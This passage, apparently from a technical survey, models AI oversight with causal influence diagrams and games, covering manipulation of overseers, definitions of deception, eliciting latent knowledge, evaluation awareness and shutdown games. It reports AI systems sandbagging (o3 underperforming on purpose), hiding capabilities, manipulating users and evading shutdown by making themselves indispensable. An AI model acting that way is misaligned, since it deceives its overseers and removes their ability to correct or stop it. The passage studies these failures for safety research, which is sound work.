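where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type and θⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the team's human puts on type 1. Only the human knows this weight. The humans each state which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. M's assistant can also commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

For illustration, suppose θ is 0.9 for team M and 0.2 for team T.

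| Vaccines made | Team M's reward | Team T's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of type 1 | 81 | 18 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 of type 2 | 9 | 72 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If both humans state their real preferences, the assistants might compromise on 50 vaccines of each type. But M's assistant can threaten to destroy everything unless T's human asks for type 1. Giving in is worth 18 to T's human and refusing is worth 0, so T's human gives in. T's assistant then learns the wrong goal and helps make 90 vaccines of type 1, and M's reward rises from 50 to 81. The threat works only if M's assistant can commit to it, because carrying it out would also leave team M with nothing.

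A learner could manipulate a helper's training in a similar way, without tampering with the helper directly. Suppose the same engineer rates a coding model's work and an AI reviewer's complaints about it. If the coding model's explanations persuade the engineer that complaints about error handling are pedantic, the engineer will give those complaints low ratings. The reviewer will learn to stop making them, and the coding model will get approval more easily.

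Manipulation also makes feedback less informative. In an informal summary of the paper, Ward (2022) describes a manipulator that can make anyone behave in any way and has no preference about who behaves how. Observers then can't learn anything about a person's preferences from their behaviour. Even if no manipulation takes place, observers who don't know this can't tell whether the behaviour reflects the person's own preferences.

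### Does a shared prior prevent manipulation?

Ward and colleagues propose a *shared value prior*, an assumption that all the humans want similar things. Each assistant can then learn about its own human by watching the other humans, which gives it a reason not to interfere with their behaviour.

In the vaccine game, the two humans' values of θ are assumed to differ by less than 1/18. Fifty vaccines of each type are always worth 50, while 90 of type 1 are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. If M's human prefers type 1 and T's human prefers type 2, their values of θ lie on opposite sides of 1/2. Since they differ by less than 1/18, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so both humans are better off with 50 of each. M's assistant can discover this only if T's human answers freely.

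The remedy works in this example but achieves little, as a calculation with the same payoffs shows. If the assumption is true, the humans nearly agree, so M could gain at most 5 by imposing its preferred outcome. If it is false, the assistant misunderstands its own human. With θ at 0.9 and 0.2, M's assistant would hear the two humans disagree and conclude that its human wanted a compromise. It would then earn 50, although 90 vaccines of type 1 would have been worth 81, so its owner would have a good reason to remove the prior.

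Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's summary, called the prior "a temporary solution at best", because once the assistant has learned what it can about its human's preferences, watching other people is no longer useful, but influencing them may be. Ward accepted this and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time. He wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, but thought it was the right type of solution. Another commenter noted that if there were many humans, an assistant could watch enough of them to learn its goal and manipulate the rest.

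The remedy is a poor fit for most oversight games because it relies on the manipulator being unsure of its own goal. A learner rewarded for approval gains from approval whatever the engineer's deeper preferences are, so it would learn nothing useful by leaving the engineer undisturbed.

Researchers also disagree about what manipulation is. Ward defines it as influencing someone's actions in a way that lowers their utility. Shah objected that almost anything one tells a group makes someone worse off, so nearly all communication with groups would count as manipulation. The definition is easier to apply with only one overseer, but it still requires knowing what is good for the overseer.

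### What counts as deception

In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) first tried to define deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions. In their *shutdown game*, an AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability and knows which. It chooses whether to help humans. The human sees this choice, but not the AI's type, and decides whether to shut the AI down. The AI gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it doesn't. It also gets 1 for helping if aligned or not helping if unaligned, and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 otherwise.

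In one equilibrium, the AI always helps, and the human would shut down only an unhelpful AI. An unaligned AI gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and would get 1 − 10 = −9 by not helping. The human averages 0, but would average 1 if the AI's type were visible.

On this definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human because the AI's policy changes what the human does, this influence would disappear if the human could see the AI's type, and the human acts differently than they would if they could see that type. The definition also covers an AI that misleads someone as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, and one that denies a person access to information the AI itself lacks.

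A narrower definition followed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt. It uses structural causal games, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ;
3. S does not believe φ.

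A war game between S and T illustrates these clauses. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. The same structure applies when a learner's work is usually good, the learner always expresses confidence, and the overseer rejects work only when the learner expresses doubts.

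*Intention* depends on what S would do if the outcome were guaranteed. If T were guaranteed not to attack, a weak S would retreat, because it would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, which satisfies the first clause.

*Belief* depends on behaviour too. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. T leaves a weak S alone, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong. S doesn't believe this, because it behaves the same way whether it is strong or weak, so the third clause holds too.

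Each clause excludes something that resembles deception. If a learner says that its unsafe code is safe, but acts as though the code were safe and would have fixed it had it known the code was unsafe, it has made an error, and the third clause fails. If a learner changes the overseer's mind with a sound argument, it is persuading, and the second clause fails because the resulting belief is true. Concealing a flaw by leaving it out of a report is deceptive if the learner does it to win approval and the overseer then acts as though there were no flaw. It isn't deceptive if the overseer treats anything missing from the report as unknown and checks it, because the overseer then has no false belief.

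If belief is defined by behaviour, an overseer who approves everything, whatever the evidence, has no beliefs about flaws, because seeing one wouldn't change the verdict. Nobody can deceive such an overseer, although the oversight is useless. The fixed approval rule in the checking game can't be deceived either, unless the modeller redraws the overseer as a player.

### Closing off a route to the reward

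If the diagram shows a harmful incentive, the designer can change the learner's objective so that one route to the reward no longer counts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for *delicate* parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and an overseer's opinion might be another.

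To evaluate an action a, the method sets the delicate variables Z to Z_ā, the values they would have had under a default action ā. It lets everything else respond to a and calculates the resulting utility, which the learner maximises.

Suppose a coding model's reward is a test score plus a human rating. By default, the model gives a plain explanation and gets a rating of 0.5.

| Option | Test score | Rating | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
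|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough fix, plain explanation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Quick fix, flattering explanation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours flattery, but the path-specific objective favours the thorough fix because it holds the rating at 0.5 in both rows. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the objective removes the instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables.

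The designer needs to know a lot to use this method:

- *Which variables are delicate and how they affect the rest.* If flattery also affected the test score, perhaps because a sympathetic engineer chose easier tests, holding only the rating fixed would leave that route open.
- *What would have happened under the default action.* Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't identify these effects, so the designer needs a model that can simulate them.
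- *Whether side effects are likely to be harmful.* The learner no longer gains by influencing the delicate variables, but it may still influence them while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if such undirected influence is unlikely to do harm, and say that proving stability is an open problem.

A more basic difficulty for scalable oversight is that the human rating is often the only signal about quality, so holding it fixed would remove the agent's reason to do good work as well as its reason to flatter. A LessWrong post on when agents may have incentives to manipulate human beliefs raises a similar doubt about whether developers can completely cut the causal link from an agent's output to human beliefs and still get useful feedback.

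Sahbane and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two toy games. In the war game, a path-specific objective removed the signaller's influence on the target, and the signaller learned the honest policy. In the second game, the target had to guess a number from 0 to 2 using the signaller's report. The signaller gained from correct guesses, but in 10% of cases it could gain more by making the target guess wrong. It could gain reward only by influencing the target, so it learned nothing when the objective removed that influence.

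They compared this with *shielding*, which starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only if it passes a test for deception. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, while training without either method produced deception. The test examined every possible situation and assumed the target's policy was fixed. That was feasible because the games were tiny and had only one time step, and the best policies were easy to work out by hand. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

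### When the overseer doesn't know the answer

Path-specific objectives and shielding are meant to stop a system from benefiting from dishonesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest system even if all the training feedback is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a capable AI to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe.

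The model is a causal influence diagram in which the AI receives a question and answers it. A variable is *latent* for the developers if they can't observe it. In one example, an AI reads weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

An AI can know more than its overseer in two ways. It might see more, as the astronomer Johann Galle did in 1846 when he observed Neptune through a telescope after others had only inferred its position. Or it might understand the same data better, as when a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements but the operator can't interpret them.

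Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real world and another for the AI's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct in the first diagram, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the second. For example, if a referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, some of the referee's honest calls will be wrong. Under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information. Rewarding truthful answers therefore looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

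The difficulty is that an evaluator, perhaps a human, has to decide which answers are true. The AI gets 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. It can maximise this by being honest and correct, or by being an *evaluation simulator*, which predicts what the evaluator will think. There are two main results:

- If the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, every AI that maximises the training reward is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.
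- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may produce an evaluation simulator.

The first result doesn't apply when mistakes are random. If an engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs, the truth is still the best prediction of the label. But if the engineer labels as sound 90% of the programs that have hard-coded answers, an AI that recognises these programs matches the label 90% of the time by calling them sound and only 10% of the time by telling the truth.

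The second result is the impossibility theorem. Suppose an AI learns to judge code from examples that a human engineer has labelled correctly. The policies "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward in training. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such code. A training method that can't distinguish the two policies on that data may produce either.

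The proof is short because it relies mainly on the indifference assumption. Real training methods are not neutral between all the policies that fit the data, and they might favour honest ones. But the assumption concerns what the developers know, so they would need evidence that their method favours honesty. The theorem shows that developers can't rule out an evaluation simulator, but not that one is likely.

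### Which assumptions a helper could relax

The theorem and the model behind it rest on several assumptions:

- The training reward depends only on things the developers can observe, and the method doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well in training.
- The evaluator is always right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The evaluator reports its best guess and has a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues say is still too optimistic.
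- The AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them. The AI also makes no mistakes about what it observes.
- Questions ask for the value of a variable, and an honest answer is a single best guess, with no probabilities attached.

The first result, on learnable mistakes, also requires that the AI's answer affect nothing in the environment except its reward. The result therefore does not cover an AI that can change the evidence, which an overseer might worry about.

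Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but their assumptions suggest where a helper could make a difference, most obviously by reducing the evaluator's mistakes. A helper that explains the drone's laser measurements gives the operator information they could not get from the raw data. In the diagram, this is a new information link to the evaluator. The evaluator may then be wrong in far fewer situations, but the theorem still applies if even one remains. The helper's explanation is also about something the operator can't check, so training the helper raises the same problem.

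A helper could also add harder cases to training. Suppose it plants subtle bugs in 5% of the programs and the developers keep a record of them. An AI that predicts what an unaided engineer would say gets those 5% wrong, while an honest AI gets everything right, so training favours honesty over predicting the engineer. But training doesn't rule out an AI that predicts the developers' records and reports only bugs that look planted. The planted bugs therefore have to resemble those the learner would introduce itself.

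The most useful assumption to relax may be that training depends only on behaviour. If a helper could read the learner's beliefs from its internal activations, the developers could distinguish two AIs that give identical answers. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from such interpretability methods as a direction for future work. The developers would have to test the readings on questions with known answers and then trust them on the rest.

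Finally, the overseer could aim for less than the theorem requires. Eliciting latent knowledge requires an AI that answers honestly even when it gains nothing from honesty, as in ordinary use after training. Mechanism design instead makes honesty the AI's best strategy in each situation, as a well-designed auction makes it best for bidders to bid what the object is worth to them. An oversight scheme that keeps checking and retraining the learner takes this approach. It needs no assumption about how honesty generalises, but it works only while the checks continue, and only on questions where a check can find the truth.

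## When the players disagree about the game

Checks deter a learner only if it expects them. A standard MAID assumes that the diagram is *common knowledge*, which means that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

In oversight, a learner may be unsure whether it is being tested, or wrong about what the overseer wants. An ordinary MAID can represent uncertainty with a chance node, but only if the players agree on the probabilities. Suppose the helper checks all the work in tests and none in real use, and the learner can't tell the two apart. If a share t of tasks are tests, a shortcut is worth 1 − t to the learner and honest work is worth 0.6, so the learner does honest work when t is above 0.4.

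Suppose only 1% of tasks are tests, but the learner believes half of them are. The learner works honestly, while an overseer who solved the diagram with the true figure would predict that it always takes a shortcut. The node for "test or real task" has only one probability table, so a single MAID can't represent both the true rate and the learner's belief.

### What models believe about their situation

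In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Because the models were asked to sort the transcripts, these scores don't measure whether they consider the question unprompted.

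A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a model that correctly concludes it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

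In one test, OpenAI's o3 learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in its reinforcement learning. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, with reviewers confirming it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI.

Evidence on whether such beliefs change behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), altering a model's internal sense of being tested shifts its safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift vary across models. Adding or removing explicit statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test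 and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

### Diagrams that contain beliefs about diagrams

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend MAIDs to players with different beliefs about the game. An *incomplete-information MAID* (II-MAID) consists of:

- a set of players;
- a set **S** of *subjective MAIDs*;
- one member of **S**, written S*, that describes the real situation.

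Each subjective MAID S contains an ordinary MAID and, for each player, a probability distribution over the members of **S**. Pᵢ(S′; S) is the probability that player i gives to S′ when S is the real situation. Because S′ also contains beliefs, a player who considers S′ possible has beliefs about the other players' beliefs, which are called *higher-order beliefs*.

Players must also know their own beliefs, so if Pᵢ(S′; S) is above zero, player i must have the same beliefs in S′ as in S. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every player gives probability 1 to S*.

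The diagrams in **S** can differ in their payoffs, arrows and variables, so II-MAIDs may be useful for studying how to elicit an AI's knowledge when the AI and its overseer use different concepts to describe the world, a case that Friedl and colleagues' theorem excludes. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest this application but leave it to future work.

### The capability test

In Foxabbott and colleagues' main example, an AI is strong with probability 0.1 and weak with probability 0.9, and it knows which. It presents itself as strong or weak, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. It believes the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, but the human is testing for honesty.

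| | The real game | The game the AI believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The AI's report and its true strength | The AI's report only |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report was honest, −5 if it was dishonest | 1 if the AI is weak, −5 if it is strong |

The AI is certain of its version of the game and thinks this version is common knowledge. The human knows the real game and what the AI believes.

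The AI's version of the game has an equilibrium in which the AI always reports that it is weak and the human deploys it only after that report. The report carries no information, but deploying is still worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 to the human, which is better than 0. The AI therefore expects the human to deploy it every time.

The real human can see the AI's strength and deploys it only if its report is true. The AI always claims to be weak, so the human deploys it when it is weak but not in the 10% of cases when it is strong. The AI averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human averages 0.9, whereas both would average 1 if the AI were always honest.

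This outcome isn't an equilibrium of either diagram. In the real diagram, a strong AI could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by admitting its strength. In the AI's version, the human sees only the report and so can't treat strong and weak AIs differently when both claim to be weak.

The AI would have told the truth if it had understood the test, but a developer who saw the results might conclude that it prefers lying to honesty. The AI also doesn't deceive the human in the sense defined earlier, because the human has no false belief.

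### Types and common priors

The usual way to model such situations is a *Bayesian game*, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967–68. Each player has a randomly drawn *type*, which determines its payoffs and beliefs, and sees only its own type. Harsanyi's standard version also assumes a *common prior*, so all players form their beliefs by updating one shared probability distribution. Players can then disagree only because they have seen different information.

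The players in the capability test can't have a common prior. The AI gives the real game probability zero, whichever of the two games is real. A prior that led to those beliefs would also have to give the real game probability zero, and a human who started from that prior could never become certain that this game is real.

In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) calls the assumption controversial. Foxabbott and colleagues drop it and prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information and no common prior, at the stage when each player knows its own beliefs.

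The networks of influence diagrams mentioned earlier are a close predecessor. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) shows that any Bayesian game can be converted quickly into such a network, but converting a network into a Bayesian game can produce a game exponentially larger than the network. Foxabbott and colleagues say these networks assume a common prior, although Gal and Pfeffer list conflicting beliefs among the things the networks can represent.

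Gal and Pfeffer also separate a player's best policy from what it actually does. In their baseball example, each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will follow the experts' advice and a 30% chance that the other will choose a best response. An overseer could use the same approach to describe a learner that sometimes follows habits from training instead of its incentives.

### Predicting what the players will do

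In an II-MAID, a policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if each player maximises its expected utility according to its own beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the set of subjective MAIDs is finite, every variable has finitely many values and the players have perfect recall in every diagram.

This is a weak basis for predictions. The real human is certain that the AI's version of the game is false, so what they would do in that version doesn't affect their expected utility. An equilibrium can therefore have the human deploying at random there. Empty threats survive in ordinary Nash equilibria for much the same reason. But the AI thinks its version is common knowledge, so it has no reason to expect a rational human to act at random.

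Foxabbott and colleagues propose the *recursive best response* instead. It requires a finite number of levels of belief. At the bottom level, the policies of all players but one are fixed, so the remaining player has an ordinary one-player problem. The solution of that problem becomes a fixed policy one level up, and the process repeats until it reaches the real game. In the capability test, it goes as follows:

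1. Assume the AI thinks that the human expects an honest report. In the AI's version, the human's best response is to deploy after a report of "weak" and not after "strong".
2. The AI's best response to that policy is always to report "weak".
3. The real human sees the AI's strength, and their best response is to deploy only if the report is true.

The answer depends on the assumption in the first step. If the AI thought the human expected every report to be the opposite of the truth, it would always report "strong". The real human would then deploy only strong AIs. If the AI thought the human expected meaningless reports, the human in its version of the game would deploy it whatever it said, so we couldn't predict its report. Foxabbott and colleagues justify their assumption by suggesting that honesty may be the default expectation, which is reasonable but isn't part of the theory.

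The published formula for a best response also updates the player's beliefs incompletely. It removes diagrams in which the current observation is impossible, but it weights the rest by the player's initial belief without adjusting for how likely each one made that observation.

Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that all its tasks are tests, with every piece of work checked, and a 50% chance that none are. A cue appears in 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks. If the cue is absent, the probability of a test falls to 20%, so a shortcut is worth 0.8 and the learner takes it. The formula leaves the probability at 50%, so it values a shortcut at 0.5 and wrongly predicts that the learner will work honestly. A modeller can avoid this error by drawing one diagram with a chance node for "test or real task".

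Equilibria of Bayesian games can also take a lot of computation to find, and more without a common prior, as Antos and Pfeffer note in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*. The recursive method avoids searching for an equilibrium, but it may have to solve many one-player problems. If each of two players considers three diagrams possible at every level and no diagram recurs, five levels give each player 3⁵ = 243 problems at the bottom. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that solutions exist but don't analyse how long it takes to find them.

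### Are endless levels of belief plausible?

People and neural networks don't think endlessly about what others think they think, but an infinite hierarchy of beliefs doesn't require infinite memory. The whole hierarchy in the capability test fits into two diagrams that refer to each other. Ordinary MAIDs assume common knowledge, which is also an infinite hierarchy, so the objection that such hierarchies are unrealistic applies just as much to them.

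Cutting the hierarchy off at a finite level can also change the answer. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described two players who want to take a risky action together, but only in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise, their computers automatically send confirmations back and forth, each with a small chance of getting lost. Taking the risk together is an equilibrium if the circumstances are common knowledge, but when the players rely on these messages, they stick to the safe action however many confirmations arrive. A modeller who uses a finite hierarchy therefore has to justify both its depth and the assumption at the bottom.

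Models appear to reason about at least some of these levels. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, o3 reasons about what its overseers know. It has instructions not to use code but considers using it anyway because the overseers "can't know", then reasons that they would see the code run and decides against it.

The objection is more serious at the first level. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to say whether o3 believed it was in an alignment test, because its reasoning used words like "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. A precise probability for each diagram may therefore be the modeller's summary of how the learner behaves rather than something stored in the network. That summary is still useful if it correctly predicts how the learner's behaviour changes with its evidence about the game.

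### A helper that understands the learner

A helper may know what the learner believes even when the overseer doesn't. In the capability test, the helper could tell the AI that the human can see its strength and rewards honesty. The AI would then report truthfully, which would raise its average payoff from 0.8 to 1 and the human's from 0.9 to 1.

In scalable oversight, the human often can't see the AI's strength. Suppose 20% of AIs are strong, the human's payoffs are the real ones, and the human believes every report. The AI always claims to be weak, so the human always deploys it and averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. A helper that knows only what the AI believes can warn the human that the claim carries no information. The human then does better by refusing to deploy it, which gives a payoff of 0. Telling the AI about the real test wouldn't help here, because the human can't tell whether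 a report is honest, and so can't reward honesty.

Correcting a learner's mistake can also make things worse. The learner that believed half its tasks were tests was honest only because it overestimated how many were, and it would start taking shortcuts if a helper told it the true figure. An overseer could leave the mistake uncorrected, but the learner would then behave well only until it found out.

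The helper may also benefit when the learner misunderstands the game. In the checking game, a learner that wrongly believes nobody checks takes a shortcut every time. A helper that checks everything then earns 0.8 per piece of work, compared with an average of 0 in the original equilibrium. The helper therefore has no incentive to correct the learner's mistake, even though the overseer ends up with no usable work.

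The overseer also needs a way to judge the helper's claims about the learner's beliefs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test awareness in the internal activations of six open-weight models. A simple measurement of these activations distinguished test questions from real conversations in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no awareness of a test, and the measurement barely predicted which responses would show it.

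A helper that reads only what the learner writes could therefore miss a lot. Giving it access to the activations might help, but the measurement may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats.

The overseer can test some of a helper's claims. If a helper reports that an AI hides its strength because it expects a capability test, the overseer can truthfully tell the AI that deployment depends on honesty. A change in the AI's report would support the helper's explanation. If a strong AI still claims to be weak, it may not believe the announcement or may have another reason to hide. This experiment alone can't show which.

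## Proofs that an equilibrium is safe

Even when the players agree about the game, a proof that honest work is an equilibrium doesn't show that a learner will work honestly. The argument from equilibrium to safe oversight needs five premises:

1. The diagram matches the real situation.
2. Safe behaviour is an equilibrium.
3. The players are not as likely to reach an unsafe equilibrium.
4. Training reaches the safe equilibrium.
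5. The safe equilibrium persists as the learner grows more capable.

The first premise fails if the learner doesn't respond to incentives or misunderstands the game. The last two premises depend on how models learn, which proofs about equilibria mostly leave out. The easiest questions to settle with theorems are whether a safe equilibrium exists and whether unsafe ones also exist. Rivalry between two AI systems helps avoid unsafe equilibria more than a reward that everyone shares does.

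### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when a human can safely rely on being able to switch an AI system off. Their model contains the path

AI's first decision → human's request → AI's second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

In the *shutdown games* of *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), the AI's first decision may influence whether the human asks it to stop. Its second decision is whether to comply. Shutdown has a separate node because an AI that tries to comply may fail, for instance if it has already set up other agents that keep running.

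Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 that the AI shuts down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and U_{S=0} is what the utility would be if the AI shut down. There are three conditions:

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI shuts down whenever the human asks, including in situations where the human would not normally ask.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa], where pa is what the human sees.
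- *Caution*: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no harm on average.

If all three hold, then E[U] ≥ 0, so the AI does the human no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks the AI to shut down and an obedient AI complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

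Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. To see what each condition contributes, suppose (with invented payoffs) that half of users gain 1 from a longer conversation, the other half lose 3, and each user knows which group they are in.

| Missing condition | What the chatbot does | Users' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops when users ask | 0.5 |
| Obedience | Opens a new window when users ask it to stop | −1 |
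| Vigilance | Talks dissatisfied users out of asking | −1 |
| Caution | Takes over users' affairs, so that stopping would cost each of them 5 | −1 |

In the last row, the chatbot would obey a request to stop and the users are vigilant, but nobody asks because stopping it would mean losing 5 instead of 3. Carey and Everitt describe this as the AI making itself indispensable.

The guarantee concerns only averages, so it is weaker than it may sound. If 5% of users lose 3, the rest gain 1, and nobody can tell in advance who will lose, continuing has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. Users who never ask to stop therefore count as vigilant, even though 5% of them are harmed.

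Vigilance is also the hardest condition to meet in scalable oversight. Its definition uses the AI's actual policy, so an overseer may not be vigilant if the AI has misled them. An overseer who always requests shutdown is vigilant, but gets no work out of the AI. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could help by debating the merits of a plan. These advisers would then be responsible for keeping the overseer vigilant.

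The helper would have to be very reliable. In the chatbot example, suppose it warns 90% of the users who would lose from continuing, and the other 10% don't realise that they should stop. The average is then 0.5 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.35. But if each of those unwarned users lost 30 instead of 3, the average would be −1. The theorem requires vigilance with probability 1 because the loss from a rare lapse can be arbitrarily large.

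### Safe behaviour without an incentive

The shutdown theorem describes safe behaviour but doesn't show that it is an equilibrium. The AI is the only player, and the human's request is a chance node. We could turn the request into a decision and give the human the utility U. As long as the AI obeyed, a human who knew its policy would then have a reason to be vigilant, because asking at the right times would raise U. But the AI could still have an incentive to disobey. For example, a chatbot rewarded for conversation time gains by opening another window.

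Carey and Everitt examine several ways to supply the missing incentive. *Utility indifference* gives the AI a compensating reward if the human requests shutdown, so it neither seeks nor avoids the request. *Causal indifference* has the AI prepare for both possible instructions while ignoring its influence on which one it receives. In one of their examples, both methods produce an AI that obeys but still manipulates the human, because manipulation raises its reward when no shutdown request comes. The human's average utility is −¼, which is lower than it would be if the AI were shut down at the start.

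Carey and Everitt also propose maximising the AI's reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. This is safe by construction if some policy meets all three conditions. But the designer needs the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution, and a designer who had that function could train the AI to maximise it instead. They acknowledge the problem and suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

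Good outcomes alone don't show that the human is in control. In Carey and Everitt's original example, users are equally likely to gain or lose 1 from continuing. One chatbot leaves users alone and obeys them. Another manipulates them into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both give an average utility of 0.5. If the users' values changed so that they cared only about the chatbot obeying them, the manipulative one would give −1. Obedience and vigilance together rule this out, as long as the change in values doesn't make the human less vigilant.

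### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, an AI system with fixed weights proposes an action at each step, and an AI player and a human player decide what happens to it. The AI player chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

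In the off-switch game, a robot decides once whether to let a human switch it off. The model extends this game to many steps and to players that learn from experience.

The first theorem assumes that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, one function Φ tracks every player's gains from changing policy. If player i switches from policy πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs, then for every starting state

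Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the player's expected discounted reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. Each player's value is therefore Φ plus a term that the player can't influence. For the human, that extra term can depend on the AI's policy.

The theorem also needs the *ask-burden* assumption that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Under these assumptions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one state, the human doesn't lose. This is because the AI's gain means that Φ has risen, and the human's value is Φ plus the extra term, which hasn't fallen.

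The checking game can't be a potential game. In a potential game, the deterministic policies with the highest Φ form an equilibrium, since no player can raise Φ by switching, but the checking game has no deterministic equilibrium. The helper gains from making checks and the learner gains from escaping them, so no single function can track both players' gains. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of conflict that makes oversight difficult.

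The second theorem, on the existence of a safe equilibrium, assumes that both players receive the same reward at every step:

R = −λ × [an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask × [the AI asks] − c_over × [the human oversees].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty is λ, and c_ask and c_over are the costs of asking and overseeing. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state. The theorem applies if at least one pair of policies never lets an unsafe action through. It shows that, in the safe pair with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, neither player can gain by switching alone to another policy that keeps play safe.

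A further result shows that if each correction lowers the expected reward on the original task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

### An unsafe equilibrium in the same game

The shared reward removes the conflict between the players, but they still have to coordinate. The table shows the reward both players receive at a single step where the proposed action is unsafe and oversight would correct it. It uses the paper's gridworld values of 50 for the penalty and 0.1 for each of the other costs.

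| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
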